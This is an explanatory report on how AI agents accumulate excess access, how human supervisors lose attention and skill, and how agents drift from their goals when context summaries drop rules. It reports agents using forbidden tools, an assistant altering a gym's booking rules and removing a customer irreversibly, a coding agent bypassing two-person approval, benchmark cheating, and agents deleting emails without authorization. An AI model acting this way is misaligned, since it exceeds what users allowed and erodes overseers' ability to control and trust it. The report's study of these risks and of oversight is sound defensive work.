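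Some tasks may be impossible to complete within the agent's limits. A person checked 20 of the 648 tasks and judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. The sample is small, but the result fits with the 14% of analysed tasks on which no model finished cleanly. The detection program could also miss violations, because it recognises only those the designers had foreseen. An agent that found an unexpected way around its limits would pass as compliant.

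The link between capability and drift also calls for caution, because "capable" here means good at finishing these tasks. A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters finished 90% of them and drifted in 45% of runs, while a Qwen model about a hundred times larger drifted slightly less often. None of the 13 models came from OpenAI or Google.

The benchmark's most important limit for studying delayed harm is that every task takes place in a single session, so it measures how often an agent oversteps within one task but not whether its access grows over months. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that accumulate across sessions. The benchmark's results are still relevant to standing permissions, because the forbidden tools in the test worked when an agent called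 them, just as the supplier login from March still works in May. If agents regularly use access that is available but not authorized, every forgotten permission gives them another opportunity to do so.

A case from Australia suggests this also happens outside the laboratory. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, the user had not explicitly approved this method of getting the booking.

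### Do agents seek resources, or take the easy path?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued on theoretical grounds that sufficiently advanced systems with goals will tend to acquire resources whatever those goals are, since money, computing power and access help with almost anything. On this view, an agent doesn't need to desire power to begin collecting it, because power is useful even for routine tasks such as answering emails or buying gaskets.

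Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized part of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most goals tends to keep more options open. Suppose an agent can go left, where it can reach one final outcome, or right, where it can reach any of four others. If each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values, going right is better in four cases out of five. An agent that is switched off has very few options left, so for most goals the best policy also avoids shutdown.

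It is hard to draw conclusions about the firm's agent from this theorem, which concerns optimal behaviour averaged over a wide range of possible goals. Training produces imperfect agents with goals that developers have tried to shape. Collecting resources can also hinder an agent. One that only has to order gaskets has no use for an administrator account, and trying to get one would delay the order. A goal can also include limits, such as a budget. The agents that Shapira and colleagues observed mostly waited for instructions, though some had administrator rights on their machines. This is weak evidence about more capable agents, since the observed agents may simply have been poor at planning.

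A simpler explanation is that broad access is often less work. Li and Zhao (2026) point out in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that a narrow tool usually needs more information before it will run. For example, an agent must name a folder to search only that folder, but it can search the whole account without naming one. The easiest tool to use is then also the one with the most privilege. The owner gave the agent access to the whole mailbox for the same reason.

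An agent that seeks power for its own purposes should prefer the broad tool even when the narrow one is just as easy to use. If the agent chooses the broad tool because it is easier, its preference should depend on how much effort each tool takes.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test. It gave ten models requests about email, online shopping and files. For 600 requests, the model had to choose from 20 "skills", which are written descriptions of a type of task, its limits and its usual tools. For another 1,543, the model was given a skill and had to choose the tools. Each skill and tool had one of five levels of privilege, from observing only to bulk or administrative control, but the models did not see these levels.

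Across all conditions, the models failed on 36% to 53% of the skill choices and 45% to 67% of the tool choices, mostly by choosing more privilege than the task needed. When the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, they failed on only 3% to 17% of the skill choices. When choosing tools, Gemini 3 Flash failed on 4.5% of the straightforward requests and 97.8% of those where a broader tool needed less input. Convenience explains this difference much better than a general preference for power does.

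GPT-5.5 failed on 51% of the straightforward tool requests, even though convenience should have mattered least there. The scoring may partly explain this. Li and colleagues counted a choice of tools as over-privileged if it included anything outside the smallest sufficient set, so one harmless extra tool was enough to fail. They also deliberately made broad tools easier to use, so the benchmark can confirm that convenience influences models but can't establish how often real tools pose the same choice.

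The claim that models err "always toward more privilege, never toward less" is too strong. It rests on a failure rate that doesn't count answers that used too little privilege. By the benchmark's own definitions, those are the answers that remain after subtracting the exact answers and the failures from 100%, and they make up between 17% and 29% of the tool choices, depending on the model. Every model still chose too much privilege more often than too little.

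Li and Zhao, who helped produce some of the FORTIS results, draw a stronger conclusion from them. They argue that training cannot teach a model to respect the authority a user has granted, because that authority is absent from the text the model reads. They conclude that a separate mechanism must check every action against the permissions the user actually gave. But in the tool-choice part of FORTIS, the models were given the skill's written limits and still exceeded them. Missing information therefore cannot be the whole cause, although the case for an outside check is stronger if models also ignore limits they can read.

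The explanation matters to an owner because it affects which fixes will work. If convenience accounts for most of the excess access, a tool that opens the invoice folder by default and requires extra steps to open the whole mailbox should remove much of it. An agent that gathered access as a means to its goals would take those extra steps.

### Two incidents

In December 2025, a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down in mainland China for about thirteen hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 recorded incidents, describes the role of Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Engineers had given Kiro a bug to fix. It inherited one engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took the service offline.

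In a public reply in February 2026, Amazon disputed that AI had caused the outage and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Both explanations involve an account with more access than it should have had. Amazon's has some merit, because an engineer with the same access could have made the same change by hand. But it is less reassuring about agents in general, because inherited access allowed an agent to skip the sign-off rule, which existed to make a second person check a change before it took effect.

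Kiro had the excess access that made the outage possible before the outage happened, although the suddenness of the outage makes it look at first like one wrong step rather than accumulated harm. Someone who compared a list of Kiro's permissions with what a bug fix needs could have found the excess before the agent changed anything. A review of single actions misses this kind of evidence.

In the second incident, in August 2025, attackers stole access tokens, which are digital keys that let one program use another without a password. The tokens connected Drift, an AI sales chat agent made by the company Salesloft, to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own clients. Kovalsky reports that the attackers used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations and then searched the data for more credentials. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and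 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning in September.

Drift stayed within its authority, and its use of AI hardly mattered, since attackers can abuse the token of any connected program. The case belongs to this route because of the size of the loss. According to Kovalsky, the tokens carried broad access that people rarely revisited. With narrower tokens, the same theft would have exposed fewer records. The attackers' search for more credentials is also an example of composition, because each password in the stolen data could open a system that the original token did not reach.

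In both incidents, the excess access caused no visible trouble until it was used. Salesloft's customers had no malfunction to alert them, because a chat agent with too much access answers sales questions just as well as one with the right amount.

### What the security agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and the US National Security Agency released joint guidance on agents with the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists privilege first among five groups of risks, followed by design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

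The agencies want organisations to introduce agents in small stages and use them only for low-risk tasks. In its announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also lists strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* says organisations should assess how they use an agent, "never granting it broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, people should continue to approve high-impact actions.

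The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value, but this suggestion receives less attention than the controls. The espresso-parts firm could reorder gaskets with a fixed rule in its stock program. The rule would never need a mailbox, company card or administrator account.

Kovalsky describes knowing what an agent can reach as a federal security requirement, but the agencies only recommend it. Current practice falls short of this. In the survey that Zorz describes, roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system, or run a security investigation, without anyone checking its work. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% could audit every action an agent takes. Kovalsky cites another survey, sponsored by his employer, in which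 only 24% of 275 IT and security leaders in US federal agencies reported high or complete visibility into the connections through which agents act.

Even an accurate inventory goes out of date. If the firm's owner listed all five of the agent's permissions on 1 March, the list would be wrong by the middle of the month, when the agent receives the supplier login. An inventory helps only if someone updates it with each new grant, and the right interval between full reviews depends on how quickly access changes. The inventory also has to include what the agent made for itself, such as the accounts on courier websites, the copied password and the scripts that run at night, because a record of what the owner granted would omit them.

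## How do human supervision and skill weaken?

Approval requests, activity logs, quarterly accounts and inventories of an agent's access are of little use unless somebody reads them and can tell what is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to make people worse at this kind of checking.

Bainbridge wrote that when a machine takes over work in industrial plants and aircraft, the human operator still has to watch whether it works properly and take control when it does not. Both tasks become harder as the machine becomes more reliable. Experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for much longer than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking control requires skills that fade without practice and a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment, which an operator who has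 only been watching may lack. She also noted that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once done the work by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely intervene, may need the most spending on training.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and summarizes it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." The phrase covers the loss of both attention and skill. Attention can lapse within an hour and return after a night's sleep, while skill fades over months or years and returns only with practice.

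### Attention and competence in the catch rate

To stop a harmful request, a person has to examine it and then recognise what is wrong with it:

catch rate = share of requests examined × share of harmful ones recognised when examined

Suppose the espresso-parts firm's agent asks for permission before each of its 300 daily steps, and one step in 1,000 would be harmful. Over 100 working days, the owner receives 30,000 requests, of which 30 are for harmful steps. If the owner examines every request and recognises 90% of the harmful ones, 3 get through. If the owner later examines only five requests in nine, and still recognises 90% of the harmful ones among them, the owner catches 50% of all harmful requests and 15 in every 30 get through.

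Now suppose that the owner is also out of practice at purchasing after leaving it to the agent for a year, and recognises only 60% of the harmful requests they examine. The catch rate drops to 33%, and 20 harmful requests get through. A scare may persuade the owner to start reading every request again immediately, but 12 harmful ones would still get through, compared with 3 originally.

The owner's lapse in attention would barely show in the approval rate. If the owner approves every harmless request, catching 90% of the harmful ones means 27 rejections in 30,000 requests, and catching 50% means 15. The approval rate rises only from 99.91% to 99.95%.

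At 30 seconds per request, reviewing 300 requests a day takes two and a half hours, which may be longer than the owner used to spend on the emails and orders, so it would be unfair to call the owner lazy.

### How closely people watch coding agents

The best data on how people supervise agents come from programming. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of its turns, or stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

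Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the rise in auto-approval may also have occurred because Claude Code asked about every action by default and users needed time to learn how to change that. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interventions may have been necessary.

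The same figures are also consistent with a decline in supervision, because a turn can contain any number of actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's instruction typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times per 100. The comparison is rough, because the analysis defines expertise by how well someone knows the task, not by how long they have used the product.

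Interruptions are also a poor measure of vigilance. Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

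Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical. These studies show that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience and take on harder work, but they can't show whether people also catch fewer harmful actions.

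### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit, formed after many routine requests, of approving an agent's requests without examining them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole piece of work.

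A high approval rate can be correct because most requests are harmless, as the firm's example shows. The difference between 3% and 39% doesn't show whether people are paying attention, since they may reject a plan because they would like a different design. To measure attention, somebody has to plant a request that a careful reader would refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the average refusal rate, 26 of the 30 harmful requests in the firm's example would get through.

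People would probably take more care with their own code than in a rented practice environment, so the true catch rate could be much higher. The testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked through them quickly from the beginning, which would explain part of the fall. Anthropic also published the experiment to justify a change to its product. Even so, the catch rate was only 17% near the start, before testers had much time to tire, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

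People who use agents at work describe their own attention more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

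The survey also suggests that people focus on the requests that matter most. About 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. If this is accurate, the average catch rate understates how well people do on serious requests. However, the commands that Anthropic's testers approved were meant to be obviously dangerous. Salerno and colleagues point out that their participants volunteered and reported on themselves, and that the share who admit to becoming careless is probably too low.

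A busy owner who reads selectively would still miss slow harm, because they would not stop to read a slightly larger order of gaskets or ordinary-looking code with a hidden defect.

A lapse of attention can also affect later sessions. For example, a tired user who clicks "don't ask again" creates a permission that remains after the session ends. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules in effect allow almost any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

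### When more requests make review worse

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking people about more of an agent's actions can make them more likely to miss the harmful ones, because every routine request uses up attention they will need for a dangerous one.

Turan tested the idea in a simulation with 125 actions by a coding agent, labelled by hand as safe, in need of approval, or unacceptable. A language model scored the risk of each action, and those that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first *C* requests. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%. With *C* = 25, the chance was 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

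| Requests before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the reviewer did best when reviewing only some of the requests. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the direction of the curve, but not its shape, and certainly not the assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect.

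Whether reviewing fewer requests reduces harm depends on how many harmful ones go unreviewed and how much better the reviewer gets at catching the rest. Suppose the firm's owner stops reviewing 240 of the 300 daily requests, which include a tenth of the harmful ones. Over 100 days, 3 harmful actions go ahead without review. If the lighter load raises the catch rate on the other 27 from 50% to 90%, about 3 more get through. The total is roughly 6, compared with 15 when the owner tried to review everything. At the 90% catch rate, the change helps as long as the unreviewed requests include less than 44% of the harmful ones. If the catch rate stays at 50%, more harmful actions get through than before.

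Somebody therefore has to decide which requests to drop, and users may not do this well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent wanted to act, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreach.

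Extra attention also doesn't help when an approval request contains too little information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't show what the action would do (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Public reports over-represent spectacular failures, so the counts can't show how common either problem is. But they suggest that even a rested, conscientious reviewer would have approved some of these requests.

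### Replacing the reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and unsafe, now checks actions that would otherwise have gone to the user. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did no worse as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had let through.

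The best argument against worrying about human attention is that a tired supervisor matters less if something else does the checking or if the agent makes fewer mistakes. In the firm's example, an agent that causes harm once in 10,000 requests instead of once in 1,000 would make 3 harmful requests in 100 days. An owner who caught half of them would miss 1 or 2, fewer than the 3 that a careful owner missed with the old agent.

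The experiment tested the classifier on planted commands, however, and it did worse on real ones. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few people seem to review that carefully, but those who do may be the people a mistake would harm most.

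The classifier also checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. But an owner still has to know how many gaskets the firm sells in a month to notice a surplus.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the most doubtful actions without having followed the work that led to them. In 1983, Bainbridge described the same problem in automated plants, where operators get the controls back when conditions are already abnormal.

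### What happens to unused skills

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

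Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients but could not rule out others. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The researchers suggest that doctors who become used to AI may be less focused and less motivated when they work without it. If so, part of the fall came from reduced attention, and some of it might disappear once the doctors readjusted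 to working unaided.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. A supervisor of agents relies on cognitive skills like these. The sample was small, though, and the study did not follow the same pilots over time.

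Beginners face a different problem, because they have no skill yet to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior developers who had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant while they programmed. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the programming tasks slightly sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

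This study assigned the assistant at random, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. However, it covers a single session with a quiz straight afterwards, so it provides little evidence of what the developers would have known a month later. How participants used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain concepts did much better than those who handed over the task, although these groups were small and participants chose their own approach.

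Other trials confirm that the design of the assistance matters. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students received different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice sessions, but 17% worse in an exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam.

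Coding agents may resemble the ordinary chatbot more than the tutor. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their first tasks but understood the resulting code less well.

### From using AI to supervising agents

None of these studies tested people before and after they spent months delegating work to agents and supervising them. How well the results apply to such supervisors depends on how much practice they still get and which skills their job still requires.

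Supervisors of agents often get less practice than the people in these studies. The Polish doctors still performed every examination and looked at every image. At the espresso-parts firm, the colleague who used to handle purchasing no longer places orders, compares quotes or calls suppliers. If a highlighting box on a screen can weaken a skill in three months, delegating the whole task might weaken it faster.

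Not everyone delegates that completely. Anthropic reports that Stanford University's SALT Lab, which had access to usage data through a programme for outside researchers, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations with Claude and usually adapted its answers instead of using them verbatim. These were mostly short exchanges rather than tasks that ran for weeks, but someone who rewrites an agent's draft still practises writing.

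The skills may also matter less than they seem to, because a supervisor has to recognise a bad order, which is usually easier than placing a good one. In its analysis of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model rate how well each user appeared to understand the task. It counted a session as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users from intermediate level upward. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%.

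So most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little. When producing code, people in software jobs also had verified success in 34% of sessions, only slightly more than the 29% for others. If these patterns are causal, a programmer may still supervise competently after forgetting details of a language, but a purchaser who forgets which suppliers deliver late will not.

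This reassuring interpretation has two problems. The model rated users' expertise partly by how often they corrected Claude and what they asked it to check, so sessions that went well may have made their users look more expert. Also, a task can succeed without anyone catching the harm it contributes to. The firm overstocked through a series of tasks that all succeeded, since every gasket arrived on time.

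Interviews with experienced developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss, suggest how people come to know less about the code they supervise. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and then found even simple problems hard to fix. This is more a failure to learn one particular system than a loss of general skill. A good programmer who did not write the pricing script has to learn how it works before noticing that it treats every amount as euros.

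A firm can lose this kind of knowledge even if nobody's skill declines. In March, the owner's colleague knew which supplier closes for two weeks in August because she had once run out of gaskets during the closure. If she leaves in June, her successor won't learn this from experience, because the agent places the orders. Tests of unaided skill can show what individuals have forgotten, but nobody thinks to test a new employee on something only the previous one knew.

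### Do poor approvals train worse agents?

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to how agents are trained. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of their actions. A tired supervisor approves fluent, confident requests without examining them. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour agents that write reassuring summaries and oversimplified plans. Such agents are easier to approve and harder to supervise, so the next round of approvals will be even less reliable. This happens whenever supervisors' approval doesn't match the quality of the work, even if nobody intends it.

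The steps of this argument have very different support:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests reduce attention | Planted commands; practitioners' own accounts | Measured, mostly within single sessions |
| Delegation weakens skill | Doctors and developers with AI assistance | Measured in related work, not among supervisors of agents |
| Weaker skill lets more harm through | Novices fail more often when they direct agents | A correlation with success, not with harm caught |
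| Careless approvals enter training | Developers use feedback and user behaviour | Plausible, but the amount is unknown |
| Training then makes agents harder to supervise | People prefer models that flatter them | Conjecture |

For the last step, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into chatbots. Users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and gave good ratings to conversations that left their beliefs or actions less in touch with reality. This shows that approval can reward the wrong behavior, but not that any agent has learned to exploit tired supervisors. The paper presents the cycle only as a possibility.

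The approvals may also matter less in training than the argument requires. Developers can use automatic tests or feedback from other AI models instead, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the industry is moving in this direction. They see this shift as another reason to doubt that human feedback will correct bad behaviour, but it would also make models learn less from careless approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply, convincingly, that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent requests authority to act. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They base their claims about effects on the mind partly on people's own reports and on an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which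 is a very different task from supervising an agent for months.

Their slogan also treats fatigue and loss of skill as one problem, though they have different remedies. Supervising makes people tired, and breaks, shifts or fewer requests can help. Skills weaken because people stop doing the work, so someone who supervises an agent four days a week and does the job by hand on the fifth may keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. Neither is hard for a large company, but in a firm of eight people, a day of ordering by hand takes away some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

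A smaller version of the cycle requires no training. Some permission systems use a person's past decisions to predict future ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than preference. If the firm's agent worked this way, it would treat the fifty requests a day that the owner approved without reading in May as evidence that the owner wanted larger orders and faster refunds.

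## How does an agent move away from its original goal?

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. For example, a firm might instruct an agent to keep customers happy and costs down. In March, the agent explains to customers how to fit a gasket properly. By the end of May, it refunds most of them within the hour, although its instruction hasn't changed. If the owner approves fifty of the agent's requests a day without reading them, the firm may end up with a new refund policy that the owner never decided on.

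Checking the finished work can reveal drift, but by then the agent may have put a lot of effort into the wrong thing (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

"Goal" describes only behaviour here, so the firm's agent can drift from its goal whether or not it wants anything. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested treating a complex system as if it had goals when that helps to predict what it will do.

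### Four explanations for the same refunds

Goal drift is only one possible explanation for the quick refunds in May. At least three others fit, and the owner could test them by giving a fresh copy of the agent the original instruction and the current facts, but not the three months of history.

| Explanation | What might have happened in the firm | What the fresh copy would do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | After months of closing complaints, the agent treats a closed complaint as the aim | Explain how to fit the gasket |
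| Lost capability | The agent still tries to help, but can't find the fitting guide in its long history | Explain how to fit the gasket |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Keep customers happy" allowed quick refunds from the start | Refund quickly, at least in some trials |
| Fixed goal, changed circumstances | The owner asked for quick refunds in March, and strangers have since begun to claim them for parts they never bought | Refund quickly |

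If the fresh copy behaves like the old agent, the history is probably not the cause. If it behaves differently, the old agent's mistakes help distinguish drift from lost capability. An agent that has lost capability makes errors that don't favor any particular aim, while one that has drifted does competent work toward a different aim. For this firm, ambiguity in the owner's instruction is the hardest cause to rule out because the instruction is so short.

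### A short instruction in a long context

A language model works from its context, which is all the text it receives at once, including instructions, messages and the results of earlier actions. The length of the context is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The owner's instruction, at about ten tokens, is one ten-thousandth of a 100,000-token context. Much of the rest comes from customers making requests.

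*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long context and performed worse as the input grew. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites Gamage's finding that models became less likely to follow rules about what not to do as a conversation went on.

A rule can also remain in the context after the agent has lost track of what the rule applies to. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls this "binding drift", and uses "commitment drift" for cases where the goal is missing from later contexts. In the firm, binding drift would mean that the context still contains the rule "ask before ordering from the new supplier" and the names of all the suppliers, but the agent applies the rule to the wrong supplier.

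Context length alone may contribute less to drift than this suggests. Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier work with one token repeated to the same length. With one exception, the models drifted much less than after real work. But a long run of identical tokens is probably easier to ignore than thousands of emails, so length may still contribute.

### Summaries that leave out the rules

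When an agent's context nears its maximum size, the software that runs the agent usually asks the model to summarize the work so far, then replaces the history with the summary. This is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information left out of a summary no longer reaches the model, and that one session can go through many summaries.

Suppose the owner tells the agent never to change a price without asking, and each summary keeps this rule with a probability of 98%. The chance that the rule survives 35 summaries is

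0.98^35 ≈ 0.49

or about half. At one summary per working day, that takes seven weeks. If the owner gave ten such rules, about five would remain on average, and the chance that all ten survived would be below one in a thousand. For a single rule to have a 95% chance of surviving 35 summaries, each summary would need to keep it 99.85% of the time.

The model writes each summary from the one before, so a rule missing from one summary will be missing from later ones unless the owner repeats it. Random errors in a stock level partly cancel out over time, but this kind of error does not.

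Salle and colleagues measured such losses in models from early 2026. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, using the internet, or submitting code derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Few runs reached thirty summaries, so the later averages cover only the runs with the most summaries.

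On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. More frequent summaries had little effect on how well the last two models did their tasks, so an owner who watches only results would not notice that rules were disappearing. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 with few summaries to 0.38 with many.

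Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops the rules because it can continue without them. Data from 44 real coding sessions fit this explanation. The next summary dropped 19% of the users' 269 instructions overall. It dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

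When a summary leaves out a rule, the agent doesn't necessarily break it. In the program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first summary, so the loss of the rules can't explain why it started. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, provide more direct evidence on whether losing a rule leads an agent to break it. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before the first summary in any of 100 sessions. After the summary, a scripted message prompted it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

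The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had dropped the rule, but in only 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. When the researchers repeated the rule after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some of the remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary had changed the task as well as dropping the rule. In one session, for example, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam. The experiment used one fairly small model, so the rates may not apply to others.

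In a broader test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a single summary kept only 17% of such instructions on average. This is far below the 81% in the real coding sessions, perhaps because their test mostly used smaller models and inserted the instructions into long conversations, many of them made by joining unrelated ones. Instructions that people actually gave to coding agents were kept somewhat more often in the test, but no method kept more than 29% of them.

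Summarizing earlier doesn't clearly solve the problem. Some models kept about 90% of the instructions when the context was only 10,000 tokens long. But an agent that summarizes every 10,000 tokens needs ten summaries for 100,000 tokens of work, and at 90% each, an instruction has about a 35% chance of remaining after all ten.

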